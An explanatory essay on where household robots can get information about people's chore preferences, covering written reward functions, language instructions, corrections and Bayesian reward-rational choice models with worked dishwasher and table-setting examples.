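# Where robots should learn people's preferences from: task-aligned, easy-to-express and readily available signals

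## Why household robots need to learn preferences, and three tests for a source of information

A household robot does chores in someone's home, such as loading a dishwasher, setting a table or putting away the shopping. Even a robot that can do these chores may not do them the way a particular person wants, and better grippers and cameras will not solve that problem. For example, there are many ways to load a dishwasher that get the plates clean, but most of them would leave the owner wanting to rearrange things.

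*Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, starts with the example of people arguing online about the proper way to load a dishwasher, even though many manufacturers print advice in the manual. People also disagree about what counts as a set table. Some call a table set once it has a bowl and a fork on it, while others want flowers and a candle. Roboticists use the word "preference" to mean how a particular person wants a task done, beyond its being done at all.

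Robots still struggle to complete household chores. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, reported in September 2026 that its machines completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That number comes from the company itself. It counts a trial as a success when the robot finishes the whole task, so a robot could score 100% and still fold every towel in a way the household dislikes.

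One sign that people differ in how they want a home tidied comes from Housekeep, a collection of tidying problems for which online workers marked the acceptable places for each object. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) notes that different workers often accepted different places. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) offer more direct evidence in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*. They had 72 online workers each arrange six sets of household objects in a pantry, bathroom cabinet, dresser, fridge or display shelf. For one fridge, they compared five of these people with two artificial "users" who followed fixed rules, such as putting the eggs on the top door shelf. The real arrangements varied more from person to person, and the same person would also put the same kind of item in different places on different occasions.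 The comparison is small, but the variation within each person matters because a preference is often a range of results a person would be happy with. A robot that learns a single "correct" shelf for the peanut butter has learned a stricter rule than the person may hold.

### Reward functions, features and whose preference counts

A robot needs the preference in a form it can compute with, usually a reward function. This is a formula that scores states or actions by how well they match what the person wants. It weighs features, which are measurable properties of a state or action, such as an object's material or its distance from an obstacle.

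Suppose a robot is holding a large glass bowl, and its reward function has two features. A placement earns *w*₁ points if it puts glass on the top rack and *w*₂ points if it puts a large item on the bottom rack. For someone with *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1, the top rack scores two points and the bottom rack scores one. If the weights are swapped, the bowl belongs on the bottom rack. Both preferences are reasonable (Newman makes the same point about sorting dishes by material or by size), and the robot cannot tell from the bowl which one its user has.

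Choosing the features is a problem in itself. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind where people keep things: whether the spot is practical, whether it suits the person's habits, whether similar things sit together, and whether the spot makes common sense. A robot could guess at three of these by looking around the kitchen. Habit is harder to guess, because nothing about a mug shows which cupboard its owner is used to keeping it in.

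Value alignment means making the robot's objective match the person's. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates it with a human and a robot preparing a meal together, where the robot has to work out which recipe the human has in mind. Newman thinks this definition is too broad, because the objectives also match if the person gives in and starts loading the dishwasher the robot's way. He argues for a narrower "assistive" version, in which the robot must identify the person's preference and carry it out. Such a robot is "autonomous in its actions but subordinate in its goal", whereas a white cane controls neither.

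How much this restriction adds depends on which account of value alignment one starts from. The formal definition that Newman builds on, given by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), already includes the assistive restriction. It describes a game between a human and a robot in which the human's reward function determines the payoff of both, and the robot does not know that function at the start. The restriction does exclude set-ups like the one in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), where the human and the robot each have their own reward function and the researchers study how a match or mismatch between the two affects trust and team performance. That may be a reasonable design for a robot teammate, but it is hard to see why a machine that puts away someone's crockery should have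 a reward function of its own.

### What makes chores difficult

Roboticists often treat chores as rearrangement problems. The room starts in a state *s*₀, and the chore succeeds if the room ends in any state in a set *S*\*. A goal specification function φ turns these into a goal, *g* = φ(*s*₀, *S*\*). A policy, π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *g*), then picks each action *a*ₜ given the current state *s*ₜ and the goal, until the room reaches a state in *S*\*.

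Newman observes that much of the research has gone into the policy, and many benchmarks give the robot its goal. In a real home, only the person knows the set *S*\*, so the robot has to infer it, or at least the goal, from what the person does. Three properties of chores make this inference hard.

A household robot can't learn a fixed catalogue of objects in advance, because homes contain different things and their contents change. Researchers call such tasks open-vocabulary. Newman gives the example of a set of expensive crystal glasses that someone received as a wedding present. A robot may recognise a wine glass and still not know that this one never goes in the dishwasher. It has to reason from attributes (glass, fragile, expensive) to objects it hasn't encountered before.

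The order of actions matters too. A dinner party host may want the plates filled in the kitchen and then carried out, or set on the table first and filled there, and the final state can look the same either way. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly. Ten dishes can fill ten slots in 3,628,800 ways, not counting the different orders in which they could be loaded.

Preferences also change. People who repeat a task with a helper may develop preferences they did not have at first, and Newman writes that stated preferences can drift over repeated sessions, sometimes completely. So a robot that learned someone's preferences perfectly in March could be wrong about them by June, without anyone telling it they had changed.

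### In situ and ex situ information

Newman's thesis is mainly about where a robot should get its information about a person. Information is in situ if the robot gathers it while the person does the real task, and ex situ if it comes from outside the task, for example from a questionnaire about imagined cases. In a typical ex situ method, researchers show people two clips of a simulated lunar lander or a self-driving car, ask which they prefer, and train a model on the answers of many people. The same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has been very successful at tuning large language models.

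Newman's central claim is that robots can give personalised help by observing naturalistic behaviour in situ. Naturalistic behaviour is what people do to get the task done, without stopping to teach the robot. For example, they steer a robot arm towards the food they want, or move a cup to the right rack after the robot has put it on the wrong one. Information can be in situ without being naturalistic. If a robot stops halfway through the washing-up to ask where the colander goes, it collects information in situ, but the person is teaching it by answering.

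His case against ex situ data has three parts, which Newman sets out in the abstract, and they are not equally strong.

The data do seem burdensome to collect, at least where one person has to supply most of them. A method that needs many answers can collect them from many people when it is learning what people in general like, but not when it is learning what one household likes. Ramachandruni and Chernova make a similar complaint about detailed instructions and demonstrations, which a user would have to repeat for new objects and new rooms.

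Ex situ data also may not match what people want once they are doing the task. Newman says only that such data "does not guarantee alignment with in situ preferences", and none of the five contributions he lists directly compares the two kinds of data from the same people, so the size of the mismatch remains open. The distinction between the two is also less clear than the terms suggest. Newman calls his own table-setting data naturalistic, but it came from paid online participants who dragged pictures of plates and cutlery around a screen.

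The last objection is that ex situ data miss changes in preference that arise during the collaboration. This is true of a model that is trained once and never updated, but less clearly true of asking people questions in general. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, agrees that preferences shift as people interact with a system, and describes comparison questions in which each scenario follows from the person's previous choice, in order to learn a reward function that changes. A robot can always ask again, but someone has to answer, which leads back to the objection about burden.

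Newman concedes one advantage of ex situ methods such as interviews, which is that they may reveal high-level values that observation would miss because people do not always act on them. For example, a motorcyclist may want to be safe but ride without a helmet. Newman suggests using information from both ex situ methods and observation.

### The three tests

Newman writes that a good source of information should be "task-aligned, easy to express, and readily available". He argues for these properties mostly through examples and doesn't say how to measure them. The definitions and working measures that follow are additions to his thesis, meant to help compare sources.

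A signal is task-aligned to the extent that the person produced it while pursuing the same goal, in the same situation, that the robot is meant to serve. Someone who moves a bowl to the top rack of their own dishwasher meets both conditions. Someone who answers a survey about an imagined dishwasher is thinking about the right chore, but their immediate goal is to finish the survey, and the dishes are not theirs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a framework for classifying human feedback, makes a related distinction between feedback on behaviour the person has observed and feedback on hypothetical cases. Feedback on observed behaviour can still be poorly task-aligned, since a person who picks between two clips of a robot has observed real behaviour, but the clips may show a situation very different from their own kitchen.

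A signal is easy to express if it takes little time, effort, skill or attention. Most of this measure comes from the framework, which assesses "ease" by mental effort, time taken and the knowledge a person needs. Researchers can time people, ask them how tiring the work was, and check whether novices can do it. Signals range from a frown, which needs no conscious effort, to guiding a robot arm through a whole chore by remote control, which takes practice and a lot of conscious effort.

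A signal is readily available if it already occurs, or if the robot can obtain it in quantity, without special sessions or equipment. The measure is how much of it a robot could collect from a household going about its normal routine. The same framework treats availability as part of ease, but separating the two is useful for robots in homes. Glancing at something takes a person no effort, but a robot may need an eye-tracking camera to determine exactly where the person looked. Choosing the better of two clips takes little skill, but households don't produce such choices unless somebody sits down to make them.

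Bıyık's account of current practice shows that a source of information can do well on one test and badly on another. Developers usually adapt a general-purpose robot model to a new task with hundreds of expert demonstrations, most of them given by remote control. These demonstrations carry a lot of information but are slow and costly to collect. Comparisons are much easier to give, but each one provides little information, so the robot may need even more comparisons than demonstrations. He adds that people don't naturally teach each other in either way.

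His point about comparisons also shows a gap in the three tests. They cover a signal's relevance and how easy it is to obtain, but not how much the robot can learn from it or whether the robot will interpret it correctly. The 2024 framework has separate criteria for informativeness, precision and freedom from bias, and a signal could pass all of Newman's tests while doing badly on these. For example, someone might shove a pan into the nearest gap because the phone is ringing. That signal is task-aligned, effortless and readily available, but a robot that treats it as a deliberate preference about where the pan belongs would be wrong.

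Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, puts the aim as collecting data that are rich in information while making them as easy as possible to give. Losey, who sat on Newman's thesis committee, lists six ways of teaching a robot: demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, drawings, videos and language. All of these are ways for a person to teach on purpose. With the things people do anyway added, the sources of preference information fall into five groups:

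- Explicit specifications are reward functions, rules, target layouts or instructions that a person sets down in advance, and they tend to omit whatever the person did not think to mention.
- Signals given on request include comparisons, ratings and demonstrations.
- Corrections are changes a person makes to what the robot is doing or has just done.
- Implicit feedback is behaviour that carries information though nobody meant it as teaching, such as ordinary task actions, gaze and facial expressions.
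- Finished arrangements and recordings are the shelves and tables as people leave them, and footage of everyday life at home.

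## Explicit specifications: reward functions, rules and instructions

A person can tell a robot what they want before it starts work. How much information they have to provide depends on whether they use a reward function, rules or instructions. Suppose Ana, who is left-handed, wants a robot to set her a place for soup with a plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon and a glass. She wants the robot to put the plate down before the bowl, place the bowl on the plate, and put the glass on the left, where most people would not put it.

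Ana could write a reward function. In one of his experiments, Newman represents a preference as a grid of values, with a row for each location, a column for each object, and a number from −1 to 1 for how good it is to put that object there. With nine possible locations at her place at the table and six objects, Ana has to fill in 54 numbers. She could put a 1 at each object's best location and a 0 everywhere else, but then the robot couldn't choose a second-best location when a candle is in the way. The grid also scores each object separately, so the bowl gets the maximum score in the middle of the setting even if there is no plate under it.

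A target layout gives each of the six objects two coordinates and an angle, 18 numbers in all, plus an order for placing them. The layout is exact, but it fits only this table and these dishes, so if Ana buys a wider plate, the fork's coordinates will be wrong.

Rules describe relations instead. Five of them are enough to tie six objects together ("the bowl is on the plate", "the glass is left of the plate" and so on), and a sixth can fix the order. Temporal logic, a notation for what must happen when, can express the sixth as ◇(place_plate ∧ ○◇place_bowl). The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and ○ means "at the next step", so the robot must place the plate at some point and the bowl at some point after that. Ana has to find out which relations the robot can check, and "left of" still permits any distance. (A robot can also infer rules like these from finished tables, in which case Ana writes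 nothing.)

Or she could say, "Set a place for soup, and put my glass on the left." That takes twelve words and no measuring, but the robot then has to work out almost everything else from what it has learned about how people usually set tables.

### How well experts write reward functions

Most of the evidence on written reward functions comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. People usually write the reward by trial and error too, choosing weights, training the software, watching what it does and changing the weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that this was how the rewards were designed in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process.

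Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well this works in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to work on a very small problem. A simulated creature moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had to choose a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. One correct answer was one point whenever the creature is not hungry and zero otherwise.

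Even so, 53% of them submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, meaning the best way to collect the reward was not the best way to stay fed. 83% of the submissions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that participants misunderstood how the reward numbers are used. Most of them (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed. One participant gave 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. This is a sensible ranking, but the software adds up the reward from every step. A creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 a step, or up to 60 points in a run, while one that leaves for the food risks losing a point a step on the way. The best policy under these numbers is therefore never to eat. Similarly, a robot rewarded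 for every minute the kitchen is half tidy, and penalized for the mess involved in finishing, could leave the kitchen half tidy.

Participants also fitted their rewards to the learning software they were using. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had also tried, but not submitted, one that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a household, a carefully tuned reward might therefore stop working after a software update.

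This was one toy problem, and part of the result may not carry over to chores. If a robot scores only the finished table, reward doesn't build up over time, so Ana can't make the ranking mistake. She can still make it if she cares about how the robot does the job. But her task may be harder than the participants' was, since they were experts setting four numbers and she is a householder setting 54.

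Feedback can help people tune reward weights, but it may require another kind of preference information. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match another expert's preferences. Five worked unaided, and the landers trained on their rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of trials on average. The other six saw a live score, from −1 to 1, for how closely their weights agreed with the expert's choices between pairs of video clips, and their landers succeeded in 63% of trials. Both groups were very small, and their results varied widely. The score also depended on the expert having already compared 148 pairs of clips. Tuning remained tedious even with this help, as people adjusted the weights about 44 times with the score and 50 times without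 it. Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models directly on such comparisons, which removes the need for anyone to write the weights.

### Inverse reward design: the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that people will get reward functions wrong. The robot therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the reward the person intended, rather than obeying it, and interprets that evidence in light of the situations the person had in mind when they wrote it.

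Suppose Ana chose her weights while thinking of her weekday table, which has a cloth on it. One feature counts hot dishes on bare wood, and she left its weight at zero because the cloth covers the wood. On Sunday the cloth is in the wash, so a robot that takes her weights literally has no reason to keep a bowl of hot soup off the wood.

The method models how a person comes to write one set of weights rather than another:

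P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β · *w*\*ᵀ*φ̃*)

Here *w̃* stands for the weights Ana wrote, *w*\* for the weights she intended, and *M̃* for the environment she had in mind. *φ̃* is the average total of each feature that the robot would produce if it followed the written weights in that environment, so *w*\*ᵀ*φ̃* is how good that behaviour would be by Ana's real standards. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably people pick what they prefer, which here means how good Ana is at writing rewards. The higher β is, the more probability the model gives to her writing weights that lead to behaviour she really likes.

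The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible *w*\* given *w̃*. In the weekday environment the bare-wood feature is always zero, so the behaviour scores the same whether Ana's true weight on it is 0, −5 or +5. The zero she wrote therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about that weight as before. If the robot also plans cautiously, by choosing the plan that does best under the worst plausible weights, it will put the soup on a mat.

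The exact calculation takes a lot of computing, because the robot has to consider every reward Ana might have written and work out the behaviour each would produce. In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave under the written weights in the original environment, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world where the designer had planned for dirt and grass but the test maps also contained lava. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no feature for detecting lava. The researchers generated the rewards themselves, so the experiment shows that the method can cope with this type of omission, but not that its model describes the mistakes people make.

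Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the approach because many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others, as one would expect from people who wrote with particular cases in mind. But about one participant in six wrote a reward that failed even in the easier layouts, and ranking the conditions by goodness is a systematic error rather than an oversight about an unfamiliar room. A robot that assumes the written reward works well in the designer's own environment would treat such a mistake as evidence of what the person wants.

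A cautious robot that avoids whatever its user did not mention will avoid good things too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) helps the designer by searching for test environments in which the current reward produces bad behaviour. In trials with simulated designers, the most useful environments often looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment and combines these into an estimate of the reward they intended. Both methods still require someone to write reward functions.

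### Instructions in ordinary language

The best argument for explicit specification today is that people no longer need to write reward functions or coordinates. They can use ordinary sentences with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into robot movements. Almost anyone can give an instruction this way, and can use it to state an intention that would be hard to infer from behaviour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) makes this argument with the example of a robot carrying coffee. If a person demonstrates a path around a laptop, the robot has to guess which feature of the scene the person wanted it to take into account. By saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the person tells the robot which feature matters and why.

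Instructions are especially good for prohibitions. A robot might watch someone load a dishwasher for months without working out that the wedding crystal must never go in it, because it would see only that the glasses are never there. The person can state the rule in one sentence, before the robot breaks a glass.

Robots that accept instructions do not always follow them. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports separately how often a robot finished a task and how often it did so in the way requested. In one test, π0.5, a vision-language-action model, was prompted to pass a teapot in a particular way. It completed the task in 81.2% of trials but did so in the preferred way in only 18.8%.

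Their own system, ReStruct, turns the sentence into a rule. The robot's existing skills form a map of steps, such as reaching and grasping, and the possible transitions between them. A vision-language model reads the preference, divides steps where necessary (for example, "pick" into "pick red" and "pick blue"), and writes a temporal logic formula like the one for Ana's plate and bowl. Without retraining the robot, ReStruct then removes every route through the map that would break the rule, along with any recorded demonstrations that no longer fit.

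ReStruct passed the teapot as requested in all 32 trials. Across all the tasks, it followed the preference 70.9% of the time in simulation and 92.5% on a real robot. But it can only recombine what the robot has already seen demonstrated, and if the model writes the wrong formula, the robot will follow the wrong rule. The researchers also chose the preferences, many of which were about which object goes where or what comes first. Rules suit these preferences well because they are choices between a few distinct options.

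Many household preferences are matters of degree. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, point out that it is hard to convey an exact force with a phrase like "apply a bit more pressure than before". Their system learns to describe each demonstration of a task by a single number, arranged so that similar numbers mean similar movements. A person labels only the two extremes, such as the gentlest and firmest wipe. A language model then translates the instruction into a number between those extremes.

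The researchers tested TacStyle on wiping a table in simulation and on folding a T-shirt with a real arm. It came closer to the target pressure or tightness than models that learned directly from the same two labels, and did about as well as models that had labels for every style in the training data. But the language model had instructions to treat "slightly more" as a move of about 10–20% along the range, and Ana might mean a larger or smaller change. A second language model wrote all the test instructions, so the results show little about how TacStyle would handle real users' phrasing.

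*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* describes FLEX, a system that uses language to change the features the robot considers. After the remark about the laptop, it can add distance from the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics, and drop an irrelevant feature such as distance from a bowl. In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while the alternatives sometimes fell to around 0.6 or lower. In a user study, twelve people compared the robot's path with a better one and then typed comments. They rated FLEX above two other methods at understanding their intent. Their comments were partly corrections, since they were responding to a mistake. The researchers had also assigned participants a preference, so the study did not test whether FLEX could learn their own.

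FLEX uses language to identify which features matter, but it needs demonstrations to learn how much they matter. If a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the "even further". It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

### Where words run out

That last weakness is serious for personalisation, because a robot that could only follow widely shared preferences would not need to learn about its user. Describing where things go was also already hard. Newman describes a table arrangement by its objects and their features, the order in which they are placed, and the location and orientation of each one. An instruction that leaves out most of these details is ambiguous, but including them is so cumbersome that Ana could set the table herself in the time it takes to explain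 how far the spoon should be from the plate and at what angle.

The recent systems only partly address this. ReStruct handles order and object choice well, but a rule such as "left of the plate" doesn't specify the distance. TacStyle can adjust a distance or a pressure, but only one at a time, whereas Ana's place setting has up to 18 adjustable quantities. Robledo and colleagues say that even a request to wipe "firmly but slowly" would need further work. FLEX can learn that the distance to an object matters, but it can't learn from words alone how large that distance should be.

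Ambiguity does no harm, though, when the person doesn't mind how the robot resolves it. If Ana would be happy with the spoon anywhere within a few centimetres of its usual place, the robot can guess and will probably be right. Ambiguity causes problems when her preference is both precise and unusual. She may remember to mention the glass, because she knows that most people put it on the right, but she is less likely to mention habits she doesn't realise are unusual.

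### How explicit specifications do on the three tests

Whether a specification is task-aligned depends mostly on when the person gives it. If Ana asks for her glass on the left as the robot starts to set the table, she shares the robot's goal and is looking at the same table. A grid of values that she fills in on the day the robot arrives is ex situ, and it goes out of date if her preferences change and she forgets to update it.

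Reward functions are hard to express. Trained practitioners needed dozens of adjustments to set eight weights, and more than half of Booth and colleagues' participants got four numbers wrong. Target layouts require measurement, and rules require knowing what the robot can check. Short instructions are easy to express unless the preference is a matter of centimetres or degrees.

People don't write reward functions in everyday life, so they are not readily available either. Instructions are more readily available, because people already tell their guests and children how they like things done. But most people don't explain their habits when they set the table alone, and a robot that depends on instructions learns nothing on days when nobody gives one.

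## How a robot infers a preference from what a person does

A robot can watch people handle the dishes even when nobody gives it instructions. If it puts a blue cup on the top rack and its owner moves the cup to the bottom, that move is evidence about how the owner likes the dishwasher loaded. To use this evidence, the robot needs a model of how people with different preferences would behave. It can then infer which preferences would make the owner's action likely.

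### From preferences to behaviour and back

Most of these models use the same kind of weighted reward function as the glass bowl example:

*R* = *w* · *φ* = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + …

The robot can measure the features, *φ*, but it has to estimate the weights, *w*.

It also needs a way to predict choices from weights. If a person chooses an option *c* from a set of options *C*, the standard model gives the probability of that choice as

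P(*c* | *w*) = exp(β · *R*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · *R*(*c*′))

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. The rationality parameter, β, plays the same role as in inverse reward design, and at β = 0 the person picks at random. If two options differ by one point, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and more than 99% at β = 5.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If a robot knows only how far someone's choices fall short of the best available reward on average, the exponential is the formula that adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall means a lower β. This derivation makes the formula a sensible default, but it doesn't show that people really choose this way.

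Bayes' rule then turns the prediction around:

P(*w* | *c*) ∝ P(*c* | *w*) · P(*w*)

The robot multiplies the probability it previously gave each candidate preference by the probability that a person with that preference would make the observed choice. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

### Every signal as a choice

The formula needs a set of options. These are clear when a robot shows someone two clips and asks which is better, but much less obvious when someone shoves the robot's arm. Jeon and colleagues propose treating every signal as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. They call this reward-rational choice. The robot also has to map each option to something it could do, because a reward function scores robot behaviour, not shoves or button presses.

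| Signal | What the person could have done | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick clip A or clip B | The behaviour in that clip |
| Push on the robot's arm | Push it by any amount in any direction | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Leaving the robot alone | Do nothing, or switch it off | Doing nothing stands for the whole planned path; switching off stands for stopping there and staying put |

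The last row shows how a robot can learn when a person doesn't intervene. The person could have stopped the robot but didn't, so the model treats this as a choice in favour of the robot's plan.

The set of options also affects how much the robot learns. Choosing between two clips implies only that one is better than the other. A push implies that the new path is better than the path any other possible push would have produced, which can rule out many more preferences. But the robot has to guess which other pushes were possible, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make its conclusions worse.

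Researchers still use this approach. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching the robot off. The approach is attractive partly because a robot can combine different signals by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of signal is also informative. For example, someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged its arm probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

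### A worked example: the blue cup

Newman illustrates his method with a robot that puts an object in the wrong place, sees the person correct it, and learns that they like blue objects on the bottom shelf. The version below adds made-up numbers to show how the calculation works.

The robot has put a blue cup on the top rack, and the person moves it to the bottom. The robot considers three equally likely hypotheses: blue objects go on the bottom rack, cups go on the top rack, or the person has no preference. A placement the person prefers is worth 1, any other is worth 0, and β = 2. The person can either move the cup or leave it.

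If blue objects go below, moving the cup is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0, so the probability of a move is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. If cups go above, the probability is 1/(e² + 1) = 0.12. With no preference, it is 0.50. The three probabilities add up to 1.50, and dividing each by that total gives 0.59, 0.08 and 0.33.

Moving the cup takes effort, though, so someone who doesn't care where it goes would probably move it less than half the time. Suppose the effort takes away 0.5 points. The probability of a move is then 0.73 if the person wants blue objects below, 0.05 if they want cups above and 0.27 if they have no preference. The same division gives the second row below, and the other rows cover a person who leaves the cup where it is.

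| What the person does | Blue objects go below | Cups go above | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the cup, no effort | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Moves the cup, effort of 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Leaves the cup, no effort | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Leaves the cup, effort of 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

(The second row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

Effort makes the correction stronger evidence because it mostly deters people who have no reason to move the cup. When moving the cup takes no effort, someone who wants blue objects below is 1.8 times as likely to move it as someone with no preference, and this rises to 2.7 times when it takes effort.

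Silence becomes weaker evidence for the same reason. Someone who wants the cup below would leave it on top 12% of the time if moving it took no effort, but 27% of the time when it takes effort. A robot that ignores effort will therefore overestimate how likely a silent person is to approve. *MAVRL* (2026), which simulates several kinds of feedback, models people as more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes accumulate. Under that model, silence after the first misplaced cup is even weaker evidence that the person likes it there.

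A robot can combine evidence from several occasions. If the person makes the same effortful correction a second time, the probability that blue objects go below rises from 0.70 to 0.88. This assumes that the two corrections are independent once the preference is known. If the top rack was full both times, the second correction should count for less.

### What happens when β is wrong

The robot in the example assumed β = 2. Suppose the person wants cups above but moved the blue cup down by mistake. If we ignore effort, a robot that assumes β = 2 still gives the true preference a probability of 0.08. A robot that assumes β = 10 gives it about 0.00003, because it expects the person to make almost no mistakes.

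The error also takes longer to undo when β is higher. If the person keeps every later blue cup on the top rack, the robot with β = 2 needs three of them before it considers "cups go above" more likely than "no preference", while the robot with β = 10 needs fourteen. Each cup is only weak evidence against "no preference", since an indifferent person would also leave it on top half the time.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds. When the simulated people made many mistakes, a robot that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that had estimated β from earlier feedback. Assuming too low a value did less harm. If a person always picks the best option, their true preference remains among the best explanations whatever β the robot assumes, so an underestimate only makes the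 robot less sure. But when they make a mistake, the probability the robot assigns to that choice under the true preference falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β when there is no good estimate.

β can also differ between signals from the same person. Guiding a robot arm through a chore is harder than choosing between two clips, so the same person will probably make more mistakes in demonstrations than in comparisons. Many earlier methods nonetheless used one value for everything.

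This affects which signal a robot should ask for. Jeon and colleagues found in their tests that demonstrations worked best at the start and comparisons for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that the better choice depends on β, with demonstrations more informative than comparisons only when the person was highly reliable. Someone choosing almost at random from all possible paths will often pick one that reveals little, whereas a robot can select the two options in a comparison so that either answer is useful.

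They also tested this with seven people, who steered through a grid using slippery controls and answered comparisons about it. Estimating β for each kind of signal improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the robot could choose which signal to request. The study was very small and made demonstrations difficult on purpose, so it supports using separate values of β but doesn't show how much they would differ in a kitchen.

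Estimating β is awkward in a home. Ghosal and colleagues did it by giving people a known reward function to pursue and measuring how closely their behaviour matched it. In a home, this would mean asking Ana to load the dishwasher according to someone else's preferences, which is the kind of special session that learning from naturalistic behaviour is supposed to avoid. Ghosal and colleagues consider how to estimate β without such a session an open question.

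Even one β per signal may be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which studies feedback on language models, proposes changing β from one answer to the next according to how reliable each answer is likely to be. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β within each comparison. If someone compares two ways of carrying a mug while thinking only about the distance to a person, the robot sets β to zero for the distance to the laptop, so the answer doesn't affect the weight on that distance. The robot tells people which features to focus on and assumes that they comply.

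### Mistakes that are not random

A low β describes someone who makes scattered mistakes. But many human errors are systematic, and adjusting β fixes these only partly.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid world who heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a much better one. A robot that uses the standard choice model concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, since the person would otherwise have gone there. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming the standard model harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases themselves did, and a robot that knew about the biases could often account for them.

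They set β to 10 for these tests, which may have made the robot overconfident. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β helped with short-sighted people and with people who focused on the most intense moments of an experience, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. A robot with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) prove that someone could construct small biases in behaviour that, when the robot's model of the person misses them, lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. If a household meets those assumptions, making the model more accurate lowers the limit on how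 wrong the robot can be.

The robot may also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, putting the blue cup on the bottom rack because the top one is full doesn't show a preference for the bottom rack.

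In simulations with randomly chosen sets of options, this kind of error usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter, but the exceptions could be severe. The worst cases came when the robot wrongly thought the best option was available to the person and also didn't know about other options the person had. At the extreme, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one under their true preference, so the robot infers the opposite of what they want.

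### Why different preferences can explain the same behaviour

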